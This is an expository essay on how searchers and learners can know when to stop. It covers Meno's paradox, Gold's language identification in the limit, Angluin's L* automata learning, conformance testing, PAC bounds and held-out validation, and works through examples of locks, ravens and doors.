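The same bound can be nearly useless on another map. Suppose there are two groups of three towns, with roads of one kilometre within each group and 100 kilometres between the groups. The two shortest roads at each town add up to two kilometres, so the bound is 6 kilometres. But every tour has to cross between the groups at least twice, so the shortest one takes 204 kilometres. Someone who had found this tour and knew only the bound couldn't tell whether the tour was poor or the bound was weak.

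Counting the two crossings easily improves the bound here. Researchers have developed much stronger bounds, which can prove that a tour is the shortest even on some very large maps. However, a tour either uses a road or doesn't, and the guarantee for linear programs doesn't extend to such all-or-nothing choices. There may always be a gap between the bound and the length of the shortest tour that only a long search can close.

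### Meno's paradox

So far we have assumed that a searcher can recognise a solution it has never seen. In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Socrates wants to find out what virtue is, and Meno asks how he can look for something when he doesn't know what it is, and how he would recognise it if he found it. *Meno's Paradox in Context* (Ebrey, 2014) argues that the challenge concerns a particular kind of knowledge, based on explanatory definitions. On this reading, Socrates has set such strict requirements for definitions that Meno can use them to argue that we can neither propose definitions nor recognise them, which in search terms means Socrates would have neither a generator nor a success test.

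The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi stated the paradox more generally in *The Tacit Dimension*, in a passage quoted in Rekveld's *more Meno*. If we know what we are looking for, we have no problem left to solve, and if we don't, we have no reason to think that we will ever find it. Plato's solution was that discovery is remembering past lives. Polanyi concluded instead that, since people do solve problems, they must be guided by knowledge they cannot put into words, which he called tacit knowledge.

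Bradie (1974), in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, replied that one can dissolve this version of the paradox without appealing to tacit knowledge. Simon (1976), in *Discussion*, agreed, but complained that Bradie had relied on an example without explaining why it worked. Simon said the mistake was the premise that if you know what you are looking for, there is no problem, and described conditions under which that premise is false.

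His reply relies on a test and a generator. "Knowing what you are looking for" can mean knowing the solution or knowing how to test for it. The lock's owner knows that the right code makes the lock click, so the owner can recognise it without already knowing that it is 4729. The motor supplies the codes to test. In an informal version of the argument from the 1960s, Simon compared the description of a wanted result to a blueprint and the steps that produce it to a recipe. Whoever poses a problem provides the blueprint, and whoever solves it has to find a recipe. McCarthy similarly wrote that we can understand a problem completely without having any method of solving it.

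Polanyi claimed that the paradox in the *Meno* shows "conclusively" that nobody could look for a solution if all knowledge were explicit. The lock refutes that claim, because its test is entirely explicit and the search still finds something its owner didn't know.

In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), Polanyi also wrote that science has no firm rules for verifying or refuting a proposed solution, and that no rules explain how a scientist finds a good idea for starting an inquiry. If he was right, many scientific problems come without a test that anyone could write down. Simon's reply doesn't address this view, because it begins once somebody has posed a problem and supplied a way to recognise its solution. It doesn't explain how people decide which problems are worth solving.

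Even so, a goal check doesn't have to be put into words. A witness to a robbery may be unable to describe the robber's face but able to recognise it in a drawing. If an artist keeps changing the sketch until the witness says yes, the artist is the generator and the witness is the success test. The witness uses only what is visible, answers within seconds and ends the search. Polanyi may be right that people know more than they can say, but that doesn't revive the paradox, because a test that can't be put into words can stop a search as well as a written one.

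It is harder to know whether such a test stops the search correctly. We can read a written rule and apply it again tomorrow, but the witness's memory may shift after fifty sketches. The police can roughly gauge how reliable the witness is by including photographs of people who couldn't have been there and counting how many the witness picks out. This measures some of the errors without requiring an explanation of how the witness recognises faces. It works only because the police already know the right answer for those photographs, and a scientist judging a new kind of theory may have no such cases.

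Some searches begin without even an unspoken test. In his 1973 paper, Simon wrote that an architect designing an original house has no definite criterion at the start for judging a proposal. He thought this was normal, and that it was hardly an exaggeration to call all well structured problems ill structured ones that somebody has formalised. He saw no reason why ill structured problems should need new kinds of problem-solving methods, but he conceded that much of the effort goes into giving them a structure. An architect and a client may discover what they want partly by looking at designs. The design they approve may have helped shape the standard it meets, so their approval is weaker evidence of success than a click from the lock.

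## Can a learner be right and never know it?

An architect's client eventually says yes, though this is weak evidence of success, but many learners get no answer at all. Children, for example, learn a language mostly by hearing correct sentences. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) cites linguistic studies in which adults rarely corrected children's invalid sentences and children didn't fully take in the corrections they got. One of E. Mark Gold's aims in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) was to describe this kind of learning mathematically, using a game that has no success test.

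In Gold's game, a language is a set of strings, such as sentences or codes, and the learner knows which languages are possible. A presenter secretly picks one of them and shows its strings one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, but must eventually show every string in the language. After each string the learner guesses a language, and nobody tells it whether the guess is right. The learner identifies the language in the limit if its guesses become right after finitely many strings and stay right from then on.

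### Learning a list of codes

Suppose an electronic lock accepts codes of any length, and its owner has programmed a finite number of them. A guard tries to work out the complete list by watching people open the door. The guard sees only codes that work.

A simple rule is to guess that the list consists of exactly the codes seen so far. If visitors enter 4729, 17, 4729 and 005, the guard's guess grows from one code to two, stays the same when 4729 is repeated, and then grows to three. Every code on the list eventually appears. Since the list is finite, there is a point by which all of them have appeared, and from then on the guess is right and never changes. The rule works for any finite list, so it identifies every finite language in the limit.

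But the guard can never declare the list complete. Suppose the guard followed a rule to stop after those four visits and announce 4729, 17 and 005. The announcement would be correct if the owner had programmed only those three codes. But if the owner had also programmed 88, visitors could still have started with the same four entries. The guard would then have stopped at the same point and made the same announcement, which would have been wrong.

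A cleverer learner cannot avoid this. Suppose a learner stops on some data and gives a finite list as its final guess. Infinitely many codes are missing from that list, and adding any one of them to the codes the learner has seen gives another finite language. The data that made the learner stop are also the start of a presentation of this language, and on that presentation the learner stops with a wrong guess. A learner that always ends up right about finite languages can therefore never stop on any of them.

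A real guard would grow more confident after a year without a new code. That confidence relies on an assumption about how often people use each code, but Gold's presenter may hold back the last code for any length of time. The guard couldn't stop even after watching failed attempts too, because infinitely many codes would always remain untried.

Sometimes even learning in the limit is impossible. Suppose the lock may also have a fault that makes it accept every code. The presenter can then defeat any learner:

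1. The presenter shows one code over and over until the learner guesses the list with only that code. The learner must do this eventually, or it would fail on that list.
2. The presenter adds a second code and repeats both until the learner guesses the list of two.
3. The presenter continues in this way through all possible codes.

Every code appears eventually, so the presenter has been describing the faulty lock. But the learner has guessed a finite list infinitely many times, so its guesses never settle on the right answer.

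Dana Angluin (1980) worked out which collections of languages a learner can identify in the limit. Each language needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of its strings. Any smaller language in the collection that lies inside it must lack at least one of those strings. A finite list is its own tell-tale, because any shorter list inside it lacks at least one of its codes. The faulty lock has no tell-tale, because any finite set of codes is itself a possible list.

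### Making only one guess

Finite identification is a stricter goal. The learner makes one guess, stops, and must be right whatever the presenter does. In *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025) state the condition that each possibility must have a finite set of observations that fits it and no other. This "definite" tell-tale is more demanding than Angluin's, which has to rule out only the smaller languages inside the target.

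Bolander and Gierasimczuk (2015), in *Learning Actions Models*, give a short proof that such sets are necessary and sufficient. If a learner stops correctly after some data, those data must fit only one possibility. Otherwise, another possibility could produce the same data first, and the learner would stop with a wrong answer. Conversely, if every possibility has such a set, the learner can wait until it has seen all of one set and then name the possibility that set belongs to. If there are infinitely many possibilities, it can check the first set after one observation, the first two after two observations, and so on.

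Some infinite collections meet the condition. In an example based on one from Baccini and colleagues, the guard knows that the owner programmed exactly two codes and that they are consecutive whole numbers. There are infinitely many such pairs. When a visitor enters 4730, the other code could be 4729 or 4731. As soon as a visitor enters a different code, the guard knows both and can stop.

A collection of only two languages can fail the condition. Suppose the lock accepts either every code or only those with an even number of digits. A single accepted three-digit code would prove that it accepts every code. But if the guard sees only even-length codes, both possibilities remain open, however many codes the guard sees. The guard can still learn the answer in the limit by guessing "even only" until an odd-length code appears. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024)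 uses these two languages to show that no number of examples fixed in advance can guarantee a correct identification.

Bolander and Gierasimczuk applied the condition to a learner that watches what actions do. Suppose pressing a button always has the same effect on a lamp when the lamp starts in the same state. A learner that has seen the button pressed once with the lamp off and once with the lamp on knows everything the button does. But if the button might act at random, then even after fifty presses that all switched the lamp on, the next one might not. They showed that learners can finitely identify deterministic actions, whereas actions with random effects require learning in the limit.

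### Verifiable, refutable, decidable

With the two-language lock, the guard can become certain that the lock accepts every code, but never that it accepts only even-length codes. The philosopher Kevin Kelly classified hypotheses by differences like this in *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) explains the classification with an ornithologist who examines one raven after another without end.

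A hypothesis is verifiable with certainty if, whenever it is true, finitely many observations will prove it, and refutable with certainty if, whenever it is false, finitely many observations will disprove it. A hypothesis with both properties is decidable with certainty. If it is only decidable in the limit, the ornithologist's answers can settle on the truth after finitely many changes, but the observations may never prove that the final answer is right.

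| Hypothesis | Proof if true? | Disproof if false? | Classification | Topological form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first raven is black | Yes | Yes | Decidable with certainty | Open and closed |
| Some raven is not black | Yes | No | Verifiable | Open |
| All ravens are black | No | Yes | Refutable | Closed |
| Exactly two ravens are not black | No | No | Decidable in the limit | An open set intersected with a closed one |

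For the hypothesis in the last row, the ornithologist can answer no until two non-black ravens have appeared, then yes, and no again if a third appears. The answer changes at most twice. But if there are exactly two, the ornithologist can never rule out a third.

Of the earlier examples, "This problem has a solution" is verifiable but not refutable, so McCarthy's search could never establish that no solution existed and give up. Trying inputs can refute "This program is correct on every input" but cannot verify it.

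The last column of the table comes from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies nearness without measuring distances. Each point is an infinite sequence of ravens, and each finite series of observations corresponds to the set of all sequences that begin with it. A set of sequences is open if every sequence in it has a finite beginning that guarantees membership. For example, a non-black raven in seventh place guarantees that a sequence belongs to "some raven is not black". A set is closed if the sequences outside it form an open set. "All ravens are black" contains a single sequence, and no finite beginning can guarantee membership in it because a non-black raven may always come next.

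Kelly also proved that a learner can settle in the limit on the right one of several competing hypotheses exactly when each is equivalent to a list of refutable hypotheses joined by "or". The list can be infinite, as long as its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The question of whether the number of non-black ravens is finite fails this condition. A presenter could show black ravens until the learner says yes, then one non-black raven, then black ones until the learner says yes again, and so on. If the learner keeps saying yes, there will be infinitely many non-black ravens and it will be wrong infinitely often. If it stops saying yes, the presenter will show only black ravens from then on, so the number will be finite and the learner's later answers will be wrong.

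### Settling on an answer without a bell

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had described the same kind of success for computers in 1965, in a paper on what he called trial and error predicates. A predicate is a property that a number may or may not have. Putnam considered machines that may change their answer to a yes-or-no question any finite number of times, as long as the last answer is right. Such a machine can answer questions that no ordinary program can settle. For example, to find out whether a given program halts, the machine first answers no, then runs the program and changes its answer to yes if the program halts. The machine changes its answer at most once, and its last answer is always right.

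This doesn't contradict Turing's proof about halting. Turing's machine would have to give a final answer, whereas Putnam's never marks its current answer as final. Someone who reads "no" after a year can't tell whether it will change tomorrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this with William James's phrase that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer. In *The Will to Believe* (1896), James was distinguishing knowing something from knowing for certain that we know it. The four-wheel lock does give such a signal when it clicks.

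Defenders of learning in the limit argue that requiring a learner to know when it is right can prevent it from ever reaching the right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a bold ornithologist with a sceptical one. After seeing the first black raven, the bold one says that all ravens are black, and takes this back only if a non-black raven appears. The sceptic says only what the observations prove. If a non-black raven appears, both end up right. If none ever does, the bold ornithologist has been right since the first raven, but the sceptic never answers the question.

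Oliver Schulte developed a method for particle physics that looks for conservation laws, which explain why some reactions between particles never occur. From the observed reactions, it finds laws that allow all of them and rule out as many other reactions as possible. On the known data, its laws make the same predictions as five of the standard ones, including the conservation of electric charge. With about 200 kinds of particle, the method would change its laws at most about 200 times. This shows that a method without a stopping signal can give sensible answers along the way. But the method can't show that its current laws are final, because a new reaction could still overturn one of them.

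Critics object that learning in the limit puts no bound on how long a learner may be wrong and doesn't say what the learner should believe in the meantime. The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected in 1991 that learning in the limit is compatible with any behaviour in the short run. For example, an ornithologist who sees a million black ravens while insisting that some raven is not black, and only then adopts the bold rule, still reaches the truth in the limit.

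Defenders reply that a good method should also change its mind as seldom as possible. The bold ornithologist changes at most once. The strange one may have to change twice, first to "all ravens are black" and then back if a white raven appears. This reply rules out the strange method, but it doesn't fully answer Salmon. An ornithologist who says nothing for the first million ravens and then becomes bold also changes at most once, so the requirement doesn't limit how long a learner may wait before answering.

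Even with a limit on its changes of mind, a learner can't tell that it has finished unless it has used them all. The bold ornithologist can stop with certainty after seeing a white raven, but before that knows only that there will be at most one change. Computer scientists later adopted a different standard, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which requires a small error with high probability after a number of examples fixed in advance. *Language Identification in the Limit* (Shafer, 2021), a set of lecture notes, presents the limitations of Gold's definition as a motivation for PAC learning.

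### Producing valid strings without naming the language

Inspired by large language models, Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's game but changed the learner's task. The learner must produce a string that belongs to the language and that the presenter hasn't shown yet, rather than name the language. It can't test whether its string is correct. They proved that a learner can do this in the limit for every countable collection of infinite languages. The languages must be infinite because a finite one would run out of new strings.

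For example, suppose the language is an endless series of equally spaced whole numbers, running either upwards from some starting number or in both directions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that no learner can identify all such languages in the limit. But a learner that has seen 10 and 31 can infer that the spacing divides 21, so the language must also contain 52, 73, 94 and so on. After seeing any two different numbers, it can produce new ones forever and be certain that they are valid.

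The learner can do this because it may leave out most of the language. If the true spacing is 7, the learner in the example produces only a third of the numbers above 31. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe this as a tension between validity (producing only correct strings) and breadth (covering the whole range of them).

Their main theorem doesn't specify how many examples the learner needs. In *Generation through the lens of learning theory*, Li, Raman and Tewari (2024) distinguish three cases according to what this number depends on.

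In uniform generation, one number works for the whole collection. To find it, we look at the strings that all the languages still compatible with the examples have in common. If there are infinitely many, the learner can safely choose new ones from among them. Li and colleagues define the closure dimension as the largest number of different examples that can leave only finitely many strings in common. One more example is always enough, so

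number of examples needed = closure dimension + 1

For the equally spaced numbers, all the sequences containing a given example share only that number, while all those containing any two given examples share infinitely many. The closure dimension is therefore 1, and the learner needs two examples. It can count them as they arrive, so it can determine when it has seen enough and stop reading.

In non-uniform generation, the number of examples a learner needs depends on the target. Suppose the language contains either all positive whole numbers or all but one. No fixed number of examples is enough, because any new number the learner produces might be the missing one. But the learner can follow the rule that after seeing d different numbers, it produces an unseen number greater than d. If 500 is missing, every number it produces will be valid once it has seen 500 different examples. But the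 learner doesn't know which number is missing, so it can't tell when it has reached that point.

In the weakest case, generation only in the limit, the number also depends on the order of the examples. Suppose the language contains either all the odd numbers and any selection of the even ones, or all the even numbers and any selection of the odd ones. The learner can track the unbroken run of odd numbers it has seen from 1 and of even numbers from 2, then produce an unseen number from the group with the longer run. If 100 is missing from the language, the even run stops at 98 while the odd run keeps growing, so the learner eventually switches to odd numbers for good. But the presenter can show the even numbers up to 98 and then millions of odd numbers before showing 1. Until then, the learner may keep producing 100.

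The learner's outputs eventually become valid in all three cases, but only uniform generation provides a count that shows when this has happened, so that the learner can stop.

A different kind of example can also provide a stopping signal. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that see pairs of strings of which exactly one belongs to the language, without being told which. Suppose again that at most one positive whole number is missing, and the learner is told that exactly one of 12 and 500 belongs. The missing number must be 12 or 500, so the learner immediately knows that every other number is valid.

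### Lists of guesses and traces

Other recent papers return to Gold's original task of naming the language and make it easier. Charikar and colleagues let the learner submit a list of k guesses each time, and the learner succeeds if the right language is on every list from some point on. This solves the case of the lock that may be faulty, because the guard can list both "exactly the codes seen so far" and "every code", and one of them will eventually be right and stay right. Charikar and colleagues proved that k guesses are enough exactly when we can divide the collection into k parts, each of which an ordinary learner can identify in the limit. For some collections, no fixed number of guesses is enough.

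The guard can't tell from a list which guess is right. In ordinary classification, as the same paper points out, a learner with several hypotheses could test them on fresh labelled data and keep the one with the fewest errors. The guard can't do this, because every new code that fits a finite list also fits "every code". To choose between the two guesses, the guard would need the success test that Gold's game leaves out.

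Another approach gives the learner more information with each example. In *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, Papazov and Flammarion (2025) consider a learner that sees inputs and outputs of an unknown program and must find a program that does the same. Gold proved that this is impossible in general, even in the limit. One obstacle is that the learner can't tell whether a candidate program that is still running will eventually give the right output. Papazov and Flammarion showed that learning in the limit becomes possible if each example comes with a rough upper bound on the running time, because the learner can then reject candidates that take too long. The bounds are accurate only up to an unknown constant factor, but the learner can test each program together with each possible factor. A correct combination will never fail, but no finite number of examples can prove that it never will.

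A trace gives more detail by recording the steps of a computation. In *Language Identification in the Limit with Computational Trace*, the learner sees each string with the steps a machine took to accept it. If the traces are complete and correct, the learner can identify in the limit every language that a Turing machine can recognise. Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces*, showed that much less information is enough. They attach a colour to each stage of a string, from empty to complete, using a scheme chosen for each language. With k symbols in the alphabet, k + 1 colours make any countable collection of languages identifiable in the limit, so eleven colours are enough for codes made from ten digits.

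These theorems guarantee success only in the limit, but traces can sometimes let a learner stop. Suppose the keypad shows after every key press whether the code so far would open the door, and lights up the digits that could still lead to a working code. If the owner has programmed only 15 and 17, only the 1 is lit at the start. After the 1 is pressed, only the 5 and the 7 are lit, and after either of those, no digit is. A guard who has watched visitors enter both codes therefore knows that the list is complete. Colours can also let a learner stop when the list is finite. Charikar and colleagues choose them so that, whenever one language is part of a larger one, some string in the smaller language has different colours in the two. Once the guard has seen every code on a finite list with its colours, any list with additional codes would conflict with the colours seen.

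The lights don't help in the same way if the lock accepts infinitely many codes. Suppose it accepts either every code or every code except one. If it accepts every code, all ten digits light up after every key press the guard sees. But at any point the guard has seen only finitely many codes, and the exception could be longer than any of them.

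## Can a limit known in advance replace the test?

A guard who can only watch visitors can't control which codes appear. Suppose the guard can also press the keys, and can ask someone who knows the lock whether a hypothesis about it is right. Angluin showed in 1987 that trying inputs and checking hypotheses in this way are enough to learn any hidden finite-state machine exactly, and then stop. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of internal states, and each input moves it from one state to another. A simple turnstile has two states, since a coin unlocks it and a push locks it again.

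### How L* learns a machine

Angluin's algorithm, L* (pronounced "L-star"), uses membership queries and equivalence queries. For a door with buttons, a membership query is the question "Is the door open after this sequence of presses?" An equivalence query is the question "Is my hypothesis exactly right?" The answer is either yes or a counterexample, which is a sequence where the hypothesis gives the wrong result.

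A worked run in University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* can be pictured as a door with two buttons, a and b. The door is open when the number of b presses since the last reset is 3, 7, 11 and so on. Button a does nothing. The learner knows only that the buttons exist.

The learner keeps a table in which each row stands for a beginning, each column for a continuation, and each entry records whether the door is open after both. If two rows differ, their beginnings must lead to different states, because the same continuation has different results. If two rows are equal, the learner assumes for now that their beginnings lead to the same state.

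1. The learner starts with one row (no presses) and one column (no continuation). The door is shut at the start, after a and after b, so all three look like the same state. The first hypothesis is therefore a machine with one state that is always shut. The equivalence query returns the counterexample bbb.
2. The learner looks for the point in bbb where its hypothesis goes wrong. It finds that two presses of b open the door after an earlier b, but not from the start, so these must be different states. It adds the row b and the column bb. The door is shut in both states, so the second hypothesis is also always shut, and bbb refutes it again.
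3. The same analysis now adds the row bb and the column b. When the learner checks where each button leads, it finds that bbb has a row unlike the others and adds that too. Every press now leads to a row already in the table. The third hypothesis has four states, and the equivalence query returns yes.

| Beginning | Open now? | Open after b? | Open after bb? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No presses | no | no | no |
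| b | no | no | yes |
| bb | no | yes | no |
| bbb | yes | no | no |

The equivalence query is the success test in this procedure. The first and last hypotheses both agreed with everything the learner had seen, and only the answers to the equivalence queries distinguished them. Each counterexample leads to at least one new state, and the learner never finds more states than the machine has, so it needs at most as many equivalence queries as the machine has states.

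A counterexample can also provide a lot of information. Suppose we replace the four wheels of our lock with a keypad. If the first four digits after a reset are 4729, the door opens and stays open until the next reset. If any of those four digits is wrong, the door stays shut until the next reset. L* again begins with the hypothesis "always shut". Any counterexample to that hypothesis must begin with 4729, so a single equivalence query reveals the code.

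The query is this powerful only if the learner may submit "always shut" as a hypothesis. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, considered learners that must name a single code in every hypothesis. The counterexample to "the code is 0000" can then be 0000 itself, which eliminates only that code. With 10,000 codes, such a learner may need 9,999 queries, so it does little better than the motor.

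### Removing the equivalence query

Answering equivalence queries requires already knowing the machine. Engineers usually want to learn a machine because nobody has an accurate description of it, so they can only give it inputs and observe its outputs. Frohme (2019), in *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences*, notes that no method can answer equivalence queries for every such "black box" and credits this result to a 1956 paper by Edward Moore.

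Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, give a short argument that no finite set of tests can confirm a hypothesis if the learner knows no limit on the machine's number of states. Let N be the number of inputs in the longest test. Some machine behaves exactly as the hypothesis predicts for the first N inputs and differently from then on, so it passes every test even though the hypothesis is wrong about it. This machine may need many more states than the hypothesis has, but without a known limit the learner can't exclude it.

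A learner without a limit therefore can't stop with certainty after any number of passed tests, even though it chooses the tests itself. But with equivalence queries, it wouldn't need any other information. According to lecture notes from the University of Warsaw, it could go through all finite-state machines in order until it got a yes, much as McCarthy's procedure goes through the whole numbers.

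On the keypad, the learner can be certain of "always shut" only after trying all 10,000 codes, and it can never be certain if the code can be any length.

Learned models are still useful, but some conclusions from them are more reliable than others. A survey by Vaandrager, reproduced in D'Souza's *Model Learning* (2020), describes a team that built a Lego robot to press the keys of a smartcard reader for internet banking. The team learned a model with four states, which revealed a security flaw. A model of a newer version of the reader had three states and no flaw. Anyone can confirm the flaw by pressing the same keys on the old reader. It is harder to confirm that the new reader is safe, because that depends on the model having left nothing out.

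### A limit on the number of states

Suppose the learner knows that the door with two buttons has at most four states. By the end of step 3 it has found four different rows, which prove there are four different states. Another counterexample would reveal a fifth state, which the limit rules out, so the learner can stop without its last equivalence query.

If the limit is higher than the number of states found so far, the learner has to rule out additional states by experiment. Testers call this conformance testing. A common method, which Vasilevskii and Chow developed independently, can rule out every wrong machine with up to k more states than the hypothesis. Each test has three parts:

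- a beginning that leads to a known state
- any sequence of up to k + 1 inputs
- a continuation that helps to identify the state reached

The table for the door has four beginnings and three continuations. With no additional states, there are three possible middle parts (nothing, a or b), so 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 tests are enough. Allowing for ten additional states raises the number to 49,140, and twenty raises it to about 50 million.

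A cleverer method couldn't avoid this exponential growth. Moore's example was a combination lock, and our keypad shows the same difficulty. It has six states, one for each number of correct digits from zero to four and one for a mistake. In general, a lock of this kind with m states has a code of m − 2 digits. A learner that has seen only a shut door, and knows only that there are at most m states, must try every code of that length because any of them might be right. Each additional state multiplies the number of codes by ten.

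Vaandrager and Melse doubt that testers can usually justify a small limit, since adding one yes-or-no variable to a program can double its number of states. They propose limiting distance instead, with the tester assuming that every state can be reached from one of the known beginnings within k inputs, where k is small. They prove that several standard test suites for k additional states, including those of Vasilevskii and Chow, also detect every wrong machine in this much larger class. Three other well-known methods don't always do so.

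If the hypothesis for our keypad is "always shut" and k is 4, the older guarantee covers machines with at most five states, which excludes the lock. The newer guarantee covers the lock because every state is within four presses of the start, and it also covers machines with as many as 11,111 states. But the tests still have to include every sequence of four digits, and they would miss a six-digit code.

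Other knowledge about a machine can save far more work. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026), in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, studied machines in which every response after an error is another error. They gave the learner a reference that specified exactly which inputs cause errors. With this reference, the learner needed an average of 8,368 input symbols on a 115-state model of a component in a chip-making machine. L#, a modern relative of L*, had no reference and had found only 27 states when it exceeded its budget of a million symbols.

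These counts follow the standard practice of leaving out the final round of tests on a correct hypothesis. The researchers already know the true model in such experiments, so they can see when the learner has reached it. An engineer with an unknown machine would have to run that last round too, because it provides the grounds for stopping.

The reference also has to be right. In another experiment, Kruger and colleagues redirected four transitions in references for TLS, a protocol that secures internet connections. The learner that relied fully on these references learned a wrong model in every run. A false limit on the number of states is similarly dangerous, because the learner would stop with a wrong model that had passed every test.

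### Random tests

Angluin proposed a less demanding substitute for the equivalence query, in which the learner tests its hypothesis on random examples. If an example disagrees with the hypothesis, the learner uses it as the counterexample. If all of them agree, the learner treats this as a yes and halts.

The error of a hypothesis is the probability that it is wrong about one random example. If the error is at least ε, the hypothesis passes a single test with probability at most 1 − ε, and n independent tests with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. A large enough n makes the second bound as small as we like.

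The learner may test many hypotheses before it halts, however, and each one is another opportunity to accept a bad hypothesis. To keep the total risk below δ, Angluin allowed a risk of δ/2 for the first query, δ/4 for the second, δ/8 for the third and so on. These sum to at most δ, however many queries there are. For the i-th query, we therefore need

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ/2ⁱ

Since 1 − ε is at most e^(−ε), it is enough to take

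n ≥ (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i × ln 2)

With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the first query needs 100 × (3.00 + 0.69), or about 369 examples, and each later query needs about 69 more than the one before. If the learner used 369 every time, each query could add 2.5 percentage points to the risk. After forty queries, the upper bound on the risk would reach 100%, so there would be no guarantee.

On the keypad, the learner tests "always shut" by trying 369 random four-digit codes. The chance that 4729 is among them is 1 − 0.9999³⁶⁹, or about 3.6 percent. In the other 96.4 percent of runs, the learner accepts "always shut" and halts without finding the code. Angluin's guarantee still holds, because the hypothesis is wrong about only one code in 10,000, an error of 0.01 percent, and the guarantee permits 1 percent.

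A learner that has to name a code can also satisfy the guarantee with a wrong answer. Angluin showed that if enough random examples haven't included the right code, the learner may name any code it hasn't seen. If it names 0000 when the right code is 4729, it is wrong about only those two codes, so its error is 0.02 percent. That is well within the limit, even though the answer is useless to the lock's owner.

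Setting ε to 1 in 10,000 would make the random tests strict enough to find the code, but the first query would then need about 36,900 random codes, more than three times as many as there are on the whole list. If a single exception matters, trying every code in order takes fewer tests and is certain to find it.

With a probability of at least 95 percent, the learner halts with a hypothesis whose error is below 1 percent. This guarantee doesn't cover which examples the hypothesis gets wrong or how much they matter, and it applies only to examples from the same source as the tests. For instance, "always shut" has a very low error on random codes. But if the learner had sampled codes typed by visitors, nine out of ten of whom know the right one, the same hypothesis would have an error of 90 percent and would almost certainly fail within the first few tests.

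Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L∗ Algorithm in Presence of Noise* that a learner using random tests may stop too early, but may also never stop if its target isn't a finite-state machine. For example, suppose a door is open whenever people have pressed a and b equally often. No finite number of states can keep track of the difference, so the learner may keep adding states forever as it finds new counterexamples. Ye and colleagues therefore also set a maximum number of rounds, after which the learner stops whether or not it has found the target.

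### Fixing the number of examples

Angluin's random tests meet the standard of probably approximately correct learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. In this standard, ε is the permitted error and δ is the permitted risk. A learner can often meet it without testing its hypotheses separately. It takes a predetermined number of labelled examples, chooses any hypothesis that fits them all, and halts.

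Suppose there are N possible hypotheses. One with an error of at least ε fits n random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. The probability that any such hypothesis fits them all is therefore at most N × (1 − ε)ⁿ. To keep this below δ, it is enough to take

n ≥ (1/ε) × (ln N + ln(1/δ))

A limit on the number of states makes N finite. In a machine with s states and ten digits, each of the 10s transitions can lead to any of s states, and the door can be open or shut in each state, so N = s^(10s) × 2ˢ. N is enormous, but the formula uses only its logarithm. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, about 11,500 examples are enough for six states and about 61,600 for twenty. To be certain about a machine with up to twenty states, a learner might have to try 10¹⁸ codes.

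Giving up certainty makes the limit on states far more useful. The learner can count its examples, so it doesn't need anyone to tell it when it has succeeded. Finding a machine that fits them may still take a very long time, since the formula limits the number of examples and not the amount of computation.

The method also requires the target to be among the hypotheses. Otherwise, the learner may not find a hypothesis that fits, however many examples it sees. For example, a perceptron gets at most three of the four XOR examples right, so if all four are equally common, its error is at least 25 percent. The learner could still use the sample size to decide when to stop, but even its best hypothesis would be poor.

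### Held-out data

Neural networks can represent so many hypotheses that calculations like this often require more examples than anyone has. Developers therefore usually set aside some examples, called held-out data, before training and use them to measure the trained network's error. In the earlier example of a program that predicts a lock's code from its serial number, testing on held-out locks would expose a program that had merely stored the training codes in a table.

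Held-out data become a success test once someone sets a pass mark. How reliable the test is depends on the number of examples. If n examples come at random from the same source as future cases, and the program had no access to them during training, the measured success rate will be within α of the true one with probability at least 1 − γ when

n ≥ ln(2/γ) / (2α²)

Ye and colleagues use this formula, which follows from a result by Wassily Hoeffding, to estimate how much a learned machine differs from the original. For a margin of five percentage points and a 5 percent risk, it gives 738 examples.

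Suppose a locksmith wants a program that is right for at least 90 percent of locks. The locksmith holds out 738 locks and accepts the program if it predicts at least 95 percent of their codes. A program whose true success rate is below 90 percent then has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. However, the test will usually reject a program with a true rate of 93 percent, although it meets the goal. Reducing the margin between the goal and the passing score from five points to one would make such mistakes rarer, but it would take 18,445 locks. The locksmith must fix the number of locks beforehand, because using the results to decide when to stop sampling requires a different calculation.

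Developers also use held-out data to decide when to stop training a network. Training usually takes many passes through the examples. The training error tends to keep falling, but the held-out error often falls at first and then rises as the network begins to fit accidental details of the training examples. With early stopping, developers measure the held-out error after each pass, stop when it hasn't improved for a set number of passes, and keep the version with the lowest held-out error.

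Suppose the held-out error after each of six passes is 20, 14, 11, 12, 13 and 13 percent, and the rule is to stop after three passes without improvement. Training halts after the sixth pass, and the developers keep the network as it was after the third. If their goal was an error below 5 percent, they haven't reached it. Early stopping responds to a lack of progress, so it can halt at a false peak just as hill-climbing can. A longer run might have brought the error down again.

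The true error is also probably a little higher than 11 percent. The developers chose the third version because it did best on these examples, and part of its advantage may have been luck. The underestimate grows with the number of versions they compare. Suppose 1,000 programs answer 100 yes-or-no questions by guessing. Each has about a 0.2 percent chance of getting 65 or more right, but the chance that at least one does is about 83 percent. On new questions, that program would get about half right.

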